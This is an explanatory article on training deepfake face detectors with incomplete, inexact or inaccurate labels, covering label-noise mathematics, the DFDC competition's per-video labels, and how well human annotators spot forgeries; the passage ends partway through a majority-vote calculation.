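# Training deepfake detectors on weakly labelled faces: why the labels are unreliable and how semi-supervised methods cope

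## How a face-forgery detector is trained and how its labels can be weak

A face forgery, or deepfake, is a picture or video of a face that a machine-learning model has altered or generated. Some methods put one person's face on another person's head, and others change a person's expression. A deepfake detector is a classifier that takes a face image or video and returns a score between 0 and 1, where higher scores mean the face is more likely to be fake. Developers usually train the detector on examples rather than write rules by hand. They label fakes 1 and real faces 0, then adjust a neural network until its scores agree with the labels. If training goes well, the network learns to detect forgery traces, which are small signs of manipulation such as a blending edge along the jaw or an odd patch of skin.

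All of this depends on the labels. Anyone can label a photograph of a cat by looking at it, but a good forgery is made to look real, so people can't reliably label it by eye. The labels available for training are therefore often weak, meaning that they are missing for some examples, coarser than the thing to classify, or sometimes wrong.

### From a video to a score

Most detectors work on still faces, even when the question is about a video. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DeepfakeBench*, published shared code for preparing the data, because every group had been doing it differently and nobody could compare the results fairly. *Unlocking the Hidden Potential of CLIP in Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2025) uses that code, and its steps are typical:

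1. Take 32 frames from the video at even intervals.
2. Find the biggest face in each frame.
3. Turn the face upright, using predicted landmarks.
4. Draw a box around it and widen the box by a factor of 1.3.
5. Crop, and resize the crop to 256 × 256 pixels.

The numbers vary a little from group to group. *DBCF* (2026), for instance, trains on 8 frames per video and tests on 32.

A network then turns each crop into a score p. Usually it is a network that already works on ordinary pictures and that developers retrain for forgeries. In older work this was often Xception, an image classifier; recent work prefers large general-purpose models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images. Training means lowering the cross-entropy, a cost that compares the scores with the labels. For n crops with labels y and scores p it is

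L = −(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

For a fake (y = 1), only the first term of the loss counts. The loss is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 2.3 for a score of 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Each crop's contribution to the gradient is proportional to p − y, the difference between score and label. If the label is wrong, a confident and correct score therefore produces a large gradient in the wrong direction.

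The standard way to score a whole video is to average the scores of its frames. *Face2Parts* (2026) writes this as P = (1/T) Σ p, where p is the score of each frame and T is the number of frames. This rule is crude because it can hide a forgery that affects only a few frames. If a forger altered 4 frames out of 32, and the detector gives those 0.95 and the rest 0.05, the video scores 0.16 and passes as real.

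### Datasets, AUC and testing on somebody else's fakes

Four collections come up again and again in this field.

- **FaceForensics++**, by Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019), is the usual training set. In its common form it has 1,000 real videos, most of them from YouTube, and 4,000 fakes, made by running four forgery methods on each original.
- **Celeb-DF**, in its second version, has 590 real videos and 5,639 fakes by the count in *Towards Generalizable and Robust Face Manipulation Detection via Bag-of-local-feature* (2021). (Other papers count 890 real ones.) Researchers mostly use it for testing.
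- **DFDC**, the data of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, has 19,154 real and 100,000 fake videos in its training part, according to *Training Strategies and Data Augmentations in CNN-based DeepFake Video Detection* (2020).
- **DF40** gathers fakes from many forgery methods. *A Quality-Centric Framework for Generic Deepfake Detection* (2024) uses it to test a detector trained on FaceForensics++ against methods absent from the training data.

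Fakes outnumber real videos in FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and DFDC, which makes plain accuracy misleading. A program that labels every video "fake" is right on 84% of the DFDC training videos. The field therefore reports AUC ("area under the ROC curve"), the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real face. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For example, if two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two real faces score 0.6 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in three of the four fake-real pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Halving all four scores would not change the AUC, because it depends only on their order. Researchers can also compute AUC without choosing a cut-off above which a face counts as fake. This is convenient for them but can hide a problem from users, who do have to choose one.

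Papers compute AUC over frames or over whole videos, and the two figures are not comparable. *Celeb-DF* (2019) uses frames, partly because methods differ in how they combine frame scores into a video score.

A high AUC on held-out videos from the training collection is little evidence of how well a detector will work elsewhere. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the validation part of FaceForensics++ closely resembles the training part, so a detector soon does well on it. Cross-dataset testing, which means training a detector on one collection and testing it on another, is more informative. When Yan and colleagues did this in 2023, Xception trained on FaceForensics++ scored 0.964 on that collection, 0.737 on Celeb-DF and 0.708 on DFDC. Its average over eight datasets other than FaceForensics++ was 0.772, and the best of the fifteen detectors they compared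 reached only 0.788, so the more elaborate designs improved little on a plain classifier. Newer detectors do better, but their scores still depend on the test data. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) reports that AltFreezing, a detector that works on whole videos, gets an AUC of 0.775 on DFD, a collection made by Google.

This difference between the training data and the data a detector is used on is called domain shift. It is also the main reason to use weak labels, because the fakes in circulation differ from those in the benchmarks and come without exact labels.

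### Incomplete, inexact and inaccurate labels

When researchers make the fakes themselves, the labels are nearly exact because nobody has to guess which images are fake. Each fake in FaceForensics++ has a known real original and, according to *A Review of Deep Learning-based Approaches for Deepfake Content Detection* (2022), a mask that marks the changed pixels. The label may still be wrong for a single crop if the swap failed on that frame or the face detector returned a patch of background.

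Outside that setting, labels fall short in ways that Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* divides into three types. Supervision is *incomplete* when only some examples have labels, *inexact* when the labels are coarser than the thing to classify, and *inaccurate* when some labels are wrong. These types fit forgeries as naturally as they fit facial expressions, to which *Weakly Supervised Learning for Facial Affective Behavior Analysis* (2021) applies them. Its examples are a long recording with only a few labelled frames (incomplete), a whole sequence with one expression label (inexact), and expression labels that contain mistakes (inaccurate).

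| Kind of weakness | Example with forged faces |
|---|---|
| Incomplete | A benchmark with labels, plus a large pile of social-network faces with none |
| Inexact | One label, "fake", for a video in which only one of two people has an altered face |
| Inaccurate | An annotator takes a convincing forgery for a photograph and labels it "real" |

One kind of weak label can become another. When the ordinary pipeline copies a video's label to every face in it, an inexact label turns into inaccurate ones. For example, the unaltered person in the table's second row gets the label 1.

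Inaccurate labels are common well beyond faces, even when people can identify the subject by sight. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) collects estimates for image sets gathered from the web, where the share of wrong labels ranges from about 8% for ten easily confused animals to 38.5% for a million pictures of clothing.

### What a detector learns from wrong labels

Wrong labels do different kinds of damage depending on whether the mislabelled faces are real or fake. Let r0 be the share of real faces labelled "fake", and r1 the share of fake faces labelled "real". These rates can be very different. For example, annotators who judge by eye will have a low r0 and a high r1.

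Let q be the true probability that a face with a given appearance is fake, and m the probability that its label is 1. There are two routes to a label of 1. The face is fake and kept its proper label, which has probability (1 − r1)q, or it is real and got the wrong one, which has probability r0(1 − q). Adding them gives

m = r0 + (1 − r0 − r1) q

A detector trained with cross-entropy estimates m, the fraction of faces of a given appearance that carry the label 1, because it learns only from the labels. If it gives these faces the score p, its average loss is −m log p − (1 − m) log(1 − p), and setting the derivative to zero gives p = m. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove the formula for m in a more general form, where the noise rates may differ from one example to the next.

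In the mild case, errors are random within each class, so every real face has the same probability r0 of being mislabelled and every fake has the same probability r1. If r0 = 0.05 and r1 = 0.30, a face whose true probability of being fake is q gets a score of m = 0.05 + 0.65q. A certain fake scores 0.70, a certain real face scores 0.05, and a face equally likely to be real or fake scores 0.375. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the detector flags only faces whose true probability of being fake exceeds 0.69. This makes it too lenient, and the training loss does not reveal the problem.

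A cut-off of t on the true probability becomes r0 + (1 − r0 − r1)t on the noisy score. If r0 = r1, a cut-off of 0.5 stays the same, but all others move. For example, if both noise rates are 0.1, a platform that wants to remove only faces with at least a 90% chance of being fake would have to set its cut-off at 0.82.

As long as r0 + r1 is below 1, the noisy score m rises whenever the true probability q rises, so both sort the faces in the same order. AUC depends only on this order, and *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) explains that any score that sorts examples in the order of q is optimal for it. Random errors within a class, even many of them, therefore don't change the best achievable AUC.

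That result assumes enough data. Noise squeezes the scores together (here into a band 0.65 wide), so small estimation errors put more pairs in the wrong order. Menon and colleagues' bound implies that, with the rates above and equal numbers of real and fake faces, a detector whose AUC is 0.01 below the best possible on the noisy labels is at most about 0.014 below the best possible on the true ones. If both noise rates are 0.45, the gap on the true labels can be up to ten times the gap on the noisy ones. Training on noisy labels can still work, but it needs many more examples.

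### When the errors fall on the hardest fakes

People's labelling mistakes depend on the image. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which studied human labels for small photographs of objects and animals, found that annotators tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images. For forgeries, this should mean that the most convincing fakes are mislabelled most often.

We assume for simplicity that no real face gets the label "fake", so r0 = 0, and that r1 depends on the face. Then m = (1 − r1)q.

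- Face A comes from a polished forgery method. It looks perfect to a person, but leaves a regular pattern in the pixels that a network can pick up, and nearly all faces with this pattern are fake: q = 0.95. Annotators miss 60% of such fakes, so m = 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38.
- Face B is a blurry crop that could be either, with q = 0.5. The fakes among such crops are clumsy, and annotators miss only 10% of them. So m = 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45.

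A detector that fits these labels perfectly ranks B, the toss-up, above A, the near-certain forgery. More data of the same kind won't help, because the detector would still learn the wrong order. Moving the cut-off won't help either, because any cut-off that flags A also flags B.

"Hardest" has to mean hardest for the labeller here. If it meant having the lowest q, the probability that a face is fake given its pixels, the ranking would be preserved. When annotators miss more fakes only as q falls, the share they catch, (1 − r1), falls along with q, so the product of the two keeps the same order. Menon and colleagues prove that order is preserved for a wide class of such noise, in which errors peak near q = 0.5 and a further condition ties the two noise rates together. They also construct cases outside this class where the order changes. In one, annotators miss more positives as q rises towards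 0.5. Their formula gives an example with q = 0.38 a 0.26 probability of being labelled positive, and one with q = 0.5 a probability of 0.25.

If the noise rate varies from face to face but is always below one half, and is the same for real and fake faces of a given appearance, then q and m fall on the same side of 0.5, so the noise doesn't change a yes-or-no decision made at that cut-off. It can still change the ranking of faces. A face with q = 0.9 and a 40% noise rate has m = 0.58, which ranks it below a face with q = 0.7 and a 5% noise rate, where m = 0.68.

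The overall share of wrong labels, the figure people tend to quote, is a poor guide to the harm they do. When 30% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the fakes, the detector loses some useful training data and its cut-off shifts. But a far smaller share can leave the detector unable to recognise fakes from one good forgery method if all the errors fall on that method's output.

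### Memorisation of wrong labels

The algebra describes a detector with unlimited data, but real training sets are finite, and real networks are large enough to memorise the label of every example, including the wrong ones. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and memorise afterwards, which somewhat limits the harm from wrong labels.

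In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) flipped 40% of the labels at random in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained an ordinary network on the result. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many of the pictures with wrong labels. With further training, it ended up reproducing the wrong labels instead.

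The gap p − y explains why. Before the network has learned anything, all gaps are of similar size, and the correct labels have more influence because there are more of them. Once the network fits the correctly labelled examples, their gaps shrink towards zero and they have little further effect on training. The mislabelled examples still have large gaps, so they dominate the later updates and the network fits them one by one. Liu and colleagues prove that the same two phases occur in a simple linear classifier for two clouds of points in high dimension, so the effect is not specific to deep networks.

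Most remedies for label noise exploit the early phase of training. During this phase, mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss, so an example whose loss stays small is probably labelled correctly. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this rule of thumb the small-loss hypothesis. One can then drop the suspect examples, relabel them, or keep the images and ignore their labels. Liu and colleagues instead add a penalty that keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones, without identifying suspect examples. Timing matters in all of these methods. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many ways of spotting wrong labels and found that none was best in every case, but that averaging a network's predictions over the whole of training was the most reliable basis. Predictions taken only from the last epoch come after the network has done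 much of its memorising.

Filtering out high-loss examples may work less well on faces than on pictures of cats and aeroplanes. The clearest demonstrations use labels flipped at random, and *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* found that networks memorise human errors more easily than artificial ones at the same noise level. A forged face can also have a high loss either because its label is wrong or because its label is right but the traces of forgery are faint. The filter may well remove the convincing fakes that a detector most needs to learn from, along with the wrong labels.

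### Learning from faces without trusted labels

Ignoring a label but keeping its image turns a noisy-label problem into a semi-supervised one. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) defines semi-supervised learning as training on a labelled set, often only 1 to 10% of the total, together with unlabelled examples, aiming for better performance than the labelled set alone would give.

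Semi-supervised methods mostly rely on two techniques. The older one is pseudo-labelling, in which a model trained on the labelled faces assigns labels to some of the unlabelled ones, which are added to the training set before the process repeats. This risks confirmation bias, where a model trained on its own predictions becomes more confident in its mistakes. The other technique is consistency training. Blurring a face slightly or compressing it a little more doesn't change whether it is fake, so the network can be penalised for scoring the two versions differently even when the correct label is unknown. Both techniques often use two networks, a teacher that supplies the training targets and a student that learns from them. The teacher can be a separate model or, as in Mean Teacher, a running average of the student's weights.

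Ouali and colleagues stress that unlabelled data help only if the data have a suitable structure, chiefly that examples of one class cluster together and few examples lie near the boundary between classes. Faces probably don't have this structure. A fake in FaceForensics++ looks far more like its own original than like a fake of someone else, so raw appearance groups faces by person, with real and forged examples in the same cluster. The unlabelled faces help only once the network represents faces by their forgery traces, which it must first learn from the reliable labels. Semi-supervised learning in the strict sense also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same source. Faces from a social network, forged by methods that no benchmark contains, break that assumption.

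## The Deepfake Detection Challenge data: one label for a whole video

Facebook made the fakes in the DFDC collection itself, so it knew which faces it had altered. But the people who trained detectors on the data got only one label per clip, "real" or "fake", while the usual pipeline needs a label for every face it crops.

### How Facebook made the clips

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that Facebook paid 3,426 people to speak on camera for about 15 minutes each, indoors and outdoors, without professional lighting or make-up. All agreed to let Facebook alter their faces. Because time and computing power ran short, only 960 of them appear in the finished dataset. It has 128,154 clips, of which 104,500 are fake.

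Most of the fakes come from autoencoders, in which an encoder network compresses a face into a short code and a decoder network rebuilds the face from it. Facebook trained one encoder on two people together and a separate decoder for each. The encoder learns what the two have in common, such as pose and lighting, and each decoder learns what one of them looks like. Encoding a frame of person A and decoding it with B's decoder gives B's face in A's pose. Each pair needs its own model, which takes about a day to train on one graphics card. Facebook trained 6,683 models, pairing people who looked alike because that tended to work better.

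The last step is to paste the new face into the original frame and blend a narrow strip along its edge. The rest of the frame, including any other people in it, comes from the original footage.

Some of the dataset's "eight methods" are not face swaps. Two are versions of the autoencoder at different resolutions, one morphs a matching frame of the source person onto the target without machine learning, and three are based on generative adversarial networks (image generators trained against a second network that is trained to detect their output). The remaining two are a sharpening filter and a voice swap.

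Dolhansky and colleagues define a deepfake as a *video* that contains a swapped face and was made with a deep neural network, so one label per clip is complete. It also fits their intended use, picking out suspicious videos from the huge number uploaded. The competition, which ran on the website Kaggle, asked for one probability per video and ranked teams by log loss, the cross-entropy from the previous section computed over videos. Answering 0.5 every time gives a log loss of 0.69, and about 40% of the final submissions did worse than that.

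The labels also omit the type of manipulation. Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025) object in *DeepFake Doctor* that no one can therefore use DFDC to test whether a detector trained on some manipulations recognises others.

### Real faces in fake clips

Giving each face the label of its clip goes wrong in several ways.

The simplest reason a video's label can be wrong for a face is that some clips show more than one person. *Deepfakes Detection with Automatic Face Weighting* (Mas Montserrat, Hao and colleagues, 2020), by a Purdue University team that took part in the competition, points out that Facebook may have altered only one of the people in such a clip.

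Some face crops labelled fake don't contain the swap. In *DeepFake Detection (DFDC) Solution*, the notes to the winning entry, Selim Seferbekov (selimsef) mentions fakes where the face detector failed and the face crops "are not really fakes". It is unclear from the notes whether Facebook's software missed the face and so never swapped it, or Seferbekov's own software cropped the wrong spot, but in both cases the crop is wrongly labelled fake.

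A badly made swap is still correctly labelled "fake", because the face has been altered even if it looks broken. Dolhansky and colleagues report that the morphing method sometimes failed to fit its mask to the face, and that the autoencoders struggled with glasses and extreme poses. In other frames, the swap worked so well that it left no visible trace. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias, who competed for IQT Labs, note in *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II* that the traces often don't show up on every frame. The label is correct for these frames too, but the detector can learn little from them.

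Other crops contain no face at all. Mas Montserrat and colleagues found that MTCNN, the face detector that many teams used, sometimes mistook a patch of background for a face, and that BlazeFace, a faster alternative, did so considerably more often. In *DFDC*, the notes to the fifth-placed entry, Howard and Pan report that they kept a face only if it stayed in overlapping positions over at least 30 frames, which greatly reduced the number of false detections. This filter does not remove the second person's face, because that person is on screen throughout.

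None of these accounts gives a count of the wrong face labels.

### Clips with only the sound altered

Facebook also swapped the voices in some clips. If a clip with an altered voice and an untouched face is labelled "fake", every face label copied from it is wrong. Published accounts disagree about whether any clips were labelled this way.

Mas Montserrat and colleagues warn that the labels don't specify whether the face, the sound or both were altered, so clips with only altered sound give a face detector noisy labels. Dolhansky and colleagues write that they chose clips for voice swapping without regard to whether the face was fake, and did not count voice swaps as deepfakes in the competition. By their account, a clip in which only the voice is altered counts as real, which is correct for its faces.

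Kaggle's tagline for the task, reproduced in Albumentations' *Deepfake Detection Challenge*, fits the Purdue reading better: "Identify videos with facial or voice manipulations". But that is one line of publicity. Dolhansky and colleagues made the data, so their account is better evidence of how Facebook meant to label it, though it doesn't check the labels clip by clip.

The competition results give indirect evidence about whether some videos were labelled fake because of their sound alone. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias got one of their largest improvements from adding a network that analysed the sound, which suggests that the sound had some bearing on the label, though the network may have picked up something else, such as traces of re-encoding. But the top five teams used only the pictures and did well on Facebook's own clips, which limits how many fakes could have had only their sound altered.

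The test results give a rough estimate of how many clips could be labelled fake only because of their sound. If half the test clips are labelled fake, and a share s of all clips are labelled fake only because of their sound, a detector that ignores sound can't tell that share from real clips. Its best option is to give every clip that looks real a probability of s/(0.5 + s) of being fake. Even with no other mistakes, its log loss would be above 0.17 once s passed about 5%. The third-placed team, NTechLab, had a log loss of 0.170 on the clips made by Facebook. So at most about one in ten of the fakes in that test set can have been fake only in their sound, and there may have been none.

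The training clips could be different. Anyone with the data could check by comparing each fake with its original, since the pictures should match if only the voice changed. On present evidence, altered sound seems a smaller problem for face labels than the second person in the shot.

### What copying the label does to a detector

Suppose there are 100 fake and 100 real clips, each showing three people, and each fake clip has one altered face. If every face is given its clip's label, the result is as follows:

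| | Labelled "fake" | Labelled "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Fake faces | 100 | 0 |
| Real faces | 200 | 300 |

Of the 300 faces labelled "fake", 200 are real. There are 500 real faces in all, so r0, the share of real faces with the wrong label, is 200/500 = 0.4. No fake face has the label "real", so r1 = 0. By the formula in the previous section, a detector trained on these labels gives a face whose true probability of being fake is q the score

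m = 0.4 + 0.6q

This reaches 0.5, the usual cut-off, when q = 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, so the detector flags any face with more than a 17% chance of being fake. Copying labels therefore makes a detector flag too many faces, which is the opposite of what happens when annotators miss fakes.

The same calculation works for any number of faces. If each clip has k faces, one face is altered in each fake, and there are as many fake clips as real ones, then r0 is (k − 1)/(2k − 1) and the effective threshold is 1/(2k). The threshold is 0.5 for one face, 0.25 for two and 0.17 for three.

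DFDC's training part has about five fake clips for each real one. If every clip showed three people and each fake had one swapped face, a real clip would contribute three real faces correctly labelled real, and the five fakes would contribute ten real faces wrongly labelled fake. Then r0 would be 10/13 = 0.77, and because even a certainly real face would get that score, the detector would call everything fake. Mas Montserrat and colleagues repeat the real clips during training until the classes balance, which in this example would bring r0 back to 0.4.

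These label errors should not change the order of the scores. An untouched bystander in a fake clip looks much like a person in a real clip, so the errors are close to random among the real faces, and in that case the best achievable AUC doesn't change. This may not hold if Facebook's re-encoding of the altered clips left a trace across the whole frame, because a network could then learn to recognise those clips by the trace and ignore the face.

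Averaging the face scores can make even a perfect detector misclassify a clip. Trained on clean labels, it would score the three faces in a fake clip 1, 0 and 0. These average 0.33, so the clip is wrongly classified as real. The detector trained on copied labels scores the faces 1, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.6, so it classifies the clip correctly. It also classifies the real clips correctly, at 0.4. The errors from copying labels and averaging scores happen to cancel out. But the detector's log loss is 0.51, not much better than the 0.69 of a coin toss, because its clip scores are all close to 0.5.

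### Learning how much each face should count

Mas Montserrat and colleagues wanted a video score that a bystander or a patch of wallpaper could not drag down. For each crop j their network outputs two numbers. One is a logit l, which is the log-odds that the face is fake: positive for fake, negative for real. The other is a weight w, which cannot be negative. The score of the video is

p = σ( Σ w l / Σ w )

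where both sums run over all crops and σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

Suppose three faces have logits of 3, −2 and −2. With equal weights, their average is −0.33 and the video scores 0.42, so it is classified as real. With weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 2.17 and the score is 0.90.

The network learns how much weight to give each face from only the video's label, y. The derivative of the loss with respect to a face's logit, l, is (p − y)w/Σw, where w is the face's weight. The label therefore barely affects the logit of a face with almost no weight, and does little harm if it is wrong for that face. The derivative with respect to the weight is (p − y)(l − L)/Σw, where L is the weighted average of the logits. In a fake video p − y is negative, so training raises the weight of faces that look more fake than the average and lowers the weight of those that look less fake.

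In a real video it does the reverse. This needn't be a problem, because only the ratios between weights matter. A network that gave every real-looking face a small weight would still score a real video correctly, since the video's faces would all have small weights.

On top of this the team put a recurrent network, which reads the features, logits and weights of all the crops in sequence and gives a final score. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and on fake videos, at each stage on their validation clips:

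| Video score from | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the logits | 85.51% |
| Weighted average | 87.90% |
| Recurrent network | 92.61% |

The weights account for 2.4 points of the gain and the recurrent network for 4.7. An ordinary image classifier of the same design, trained separately and with its predictions averaged over frames, scored 79.25%.

For the competition, they added a second network that predicts the errors of the first and averaged the scores from several slightly different sets of crops. This lowered the log loss on Kaggle's test clips from 0.364 to 0.321, which put them 117th of 2,275 teams on the public leaderboard.

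The method still relies partly on copied labels. One of its three training losses uses single crops from random videos, each given the label of its video, so the network still trains on mislabelled bystanders. Mas Montserrat and colleagues don't report separate results for clips with several people, where the weights should help most. Multiple-instance learning avoids the copying by training on the video label alone.

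Seferbekov got some of the same benefit from a handwritten rule for averaging the scores of a video's crops, usually 32 of them. If more than about two-fifths of the scores are above 0.8, the rule averages only those. If more than nine-tenths are below 0.2, it averages only those. Otherwise it averages all of them. With 13 frames at 0.95 and 19 at 0.05, the plain average is 0.42 and the rule gives 0.95. For a single model, this cut the log loss on the public leaderboard from 0.25 to 0.22. But if the scores of everyone in the clip go into one list, the rule can correct the average when one of two people is fake but not when one of three is, because a third of the scores is less than the two-fifths required.

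*DiffusionFF* (Peng, 2026) uses a more drastic rule, taking the highest face score in each frame. Howard and Pan had expected to use the "fakest" face, but settled on a plain mean because nothing more complicated did better. The highest score is also the most vulnerable to a single false alarm.

### Comparing a fake with its original

Every fake in the training data has an original, and Facebook changed nothing where the two match. Seferbekov's data preparation scripts therefore compare them. The scripts find the faces in the original videos, cut the same boxes out of the fakes, and save a difference mask for each pair. They compute the mask with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch.

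Such a mask could be used to correct labels. If a crop from a "fake" clip matches the original, it hasn't been altered, and a short program could relabel the crop as real or discard it. This would handle bystanders, faces the swap missed, and wallpaper mistaken for a face.

The write-ups describe another purpose for the masks. Seferbekov's notes list them among the preparation steps and describe training on images with parts of the face blacked out. *Towards Solving the DeepFake Problem* (Das, Seferbekov and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in detail and calls it Face-Cutout. Das and colleagues calculate that each person's face appears in an average of 124 DFDC videos, and they worry that a network can therefore memorise the faces and their labels instead of learning to detect forgery traces. Hiding part of the face makes memorisation harder.

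The mask decides which part to hide. The program proposes shapes drawn around the eyes, nose, mouth or other landmarks, and works out what share of the altered pixels each shape would cover:

ρ = (altered pixels inside the shape) / (altered pixels in the whole mask)

It uses a shape only if ρ is at most 0.3, so at least 70% of the altered pixels stay visible, and the label doesn't change. Seferbekov does mention crops that aren't really fakes in the notes, and suggests training on larger batches so that a few wrong labels matter less in each update.

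Random erasing can black out all the altered pixels in a fake face, leaving a picture that shows only real skin but is still labelled "fake". Das and colleagues' Face-Cutout masks prevent this, so they stop training from creating new wrong labels, although they don't correct the existing ones. In their tests on DFDC, a standard image classifier had a log loss of 0.397 without erasing, 0.318 with random erasing and 0.257 with Face-Cutout. On FaceForensics++, random erasing raised the same classifier's loss from 0.215 to 0.239, while Face-Cutout lowered it to 0.178. On Celeb-DF, random erasing did slightly better than Face-Cutout.

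Other teams used the pairs differently. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias report that NTechLab blended each fake frame with its original in varying proportions and trained on the mixtures. Howard and Pan trained a network to mark the altered pixels, using difference masks as the training targets, but it overfitted, with a log loss of about 0.5, and they left it out.

All of this requires the original video. Someone who posts a forgery has no reason to post the source footage, and a face generated entirely by a model has none. Even when the source is available, it usually differs from the forgery in size, cropping and compression, so comparing their pixels shows differences everywhere, including on unaltered faces.

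Half of the competition's final test set came from the internet, and the winning model did far worse on that half. Its log loss was 0.198 on the clips made by Facebook and 0.661 on the internet clips, close to the 0.69 it would have scored by predicting 0.5 for every clip. Meta AI reports that the model's accuracy over the whole set was 65.18%. Cleaner face labels in the training clips might have improved the result on Facebook's clips, but they would not have added the kinds of video in the internet half.

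## Faces collected online and labelled by people

Dataset builders who collect suspicious videos online rarely have the originals to compare them with, so they have labelled the videos using annotators' judgement, the uploader's caption or channel, fact-checkers' verdicts and the scores of existing detectors.

### What each source of labels gets wrong

Annotators who judge by eye tend to mistake good forgeries for real photographs. How often this happens depends on the forgeries, as the experiments below show.

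Taking labels from uploaders' captions takes less work than labelling each video by hand. *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2023) gathered 2,000 deepfakes from Reddit, YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili by searching for "deepfake" in four languages, according to *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). An uploader who calls a video a deepfake is probably telling the truth, so the label "fake" is fairly safe, at least for the video as a whole. But people who want to deceive don't add such a caption, and Chandra and colleagues object that most of the dangerous deepfakes carry no label. A dataset builder who treats every video without such a caption as real mislabels these forgeries.

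Collectors can label a recording by the account that posted it instead of by its caption. *Fake Speech Wild* (2025), a collection of Chinese speech, gathers recordings by account because one account's posts are generally all real or all AI-dubbed. A collector then assigns an initial label based on the account name, the title and the sound itself. An account that posted both kinds would cause many labelling errors at once.

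Fact-checkers look for the source, so their verdicts are the best evidence for any single item, but they cover few items. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), which tests detectors on political deepfakes, started from the incident database PDID and found outside verification for only a modest part of it. Much of that part was marked "unclear either way". A verdict may also concern the claim rather than the image, so a genuine photograph with a misleading caption is "false" to a fact-checker even though nobody altered the face. Chandra and colleagues tell their labellers to mark such pictures as real.

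Labels from an existing detector repeat that detector's mistakes. If it doesn't recognise a new forgery method, it labels all the fakes made with that method "real", and a new detector trained on those labels learns to do the same.

*Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025) avoids unreliable labels by making its own fakes, over 60,000 images and 1,000 videos, on nine commercial platforms. The labels are then certain, but the researchers choose the forgeries, which may differ from those other people make.

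### How well people judge faces by eye

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, gives an average accuracy of 55.5%, with 53.2% for images and 57.3% for video. The interval for the overall figure, 48.9% to 62.1%, includes 50%, so they conclude that people do no better than guessing. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, looked only at still faces, in 36 studies with 13,197 participants. Their average was almost the same, at 56.1%, but they found it to be significantly above chance.

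People's average accuracy across real and fake faces doesn't give the noise rate for each class, because they can be much better at labelling one class than the other. Stockner and colleagues found higher accuracy on real faces than on fakes. Diel and colleagues report odds of 0.64 for detecting a deepfake, so people caught about 39% of them.

Individual experiments vary widely. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, showed 110 people 96 faces each. Half were photographs, and half were faces of invented people that ChatGPT had generated to match other photographs in background, lighting, gender and ethnicity. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 people aged 18 to 30 a set of 40 faces for 2.75 seconds each, half of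 them from the image generator Adobe Firefly. A much larger study, which *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites, had 50,444 participants and included full figures and group scenes, which may give viewers more to go on. If these people's answers became labels, the noise rates would be:

| Experiment | Real called fake (r0) | Fake called real (r1) |
|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues, ChatGPT faces | 38% | 80% |
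| Ivory and colleagues, Firefly faces | 26% | 43% |
| 50,444 participants, several generators | 26% | 24% |

The rates in the first row add up to more than 1, so a detector trained on those answers would learn the score 0.38 − 0.18q, where q is the probability that a face is fake. This score falls as q rises, so the detector would rate real faces as more likely to be fake than forged ones.

Choosing talented annotators helps a little. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested super-recognisers, people with an exceptional memory for faces, on images from the generator StyleGAN3. The super-recognisers caught 41% of the fakes, against 30% and 31% in two ordinary groups. A five-minute lesson on visible flaws, with practice and feedback, improved detection among both super-recognisers and ordinary viewers.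 Dunn, White and colleagues, in *Too good to be true*, removed images with obvious flaws before testing and found that super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15% and a more motivated one by 7%. Gilbert (2026), in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, reports that typical viewers scored only slightly above chance but were still confident.

People do better on face-swap videos. For *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) recruited 100 people to judge videos from DF40 and another 100 to judge home recordings of everyday activities, which the team had altered with public face-swapping tools. Each person saw 60 videos, half of them fake on average. Mean accuracy was 74.3% on DF40 and 78.4% on the home recordings.

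All these participants judged the face without looking anything up. A labeller who can search for the source should make fewer mistakes, but only when there is a source to find.

### Taking a vote

The obvious remedy is to ask several people. If five annotators judge a face independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

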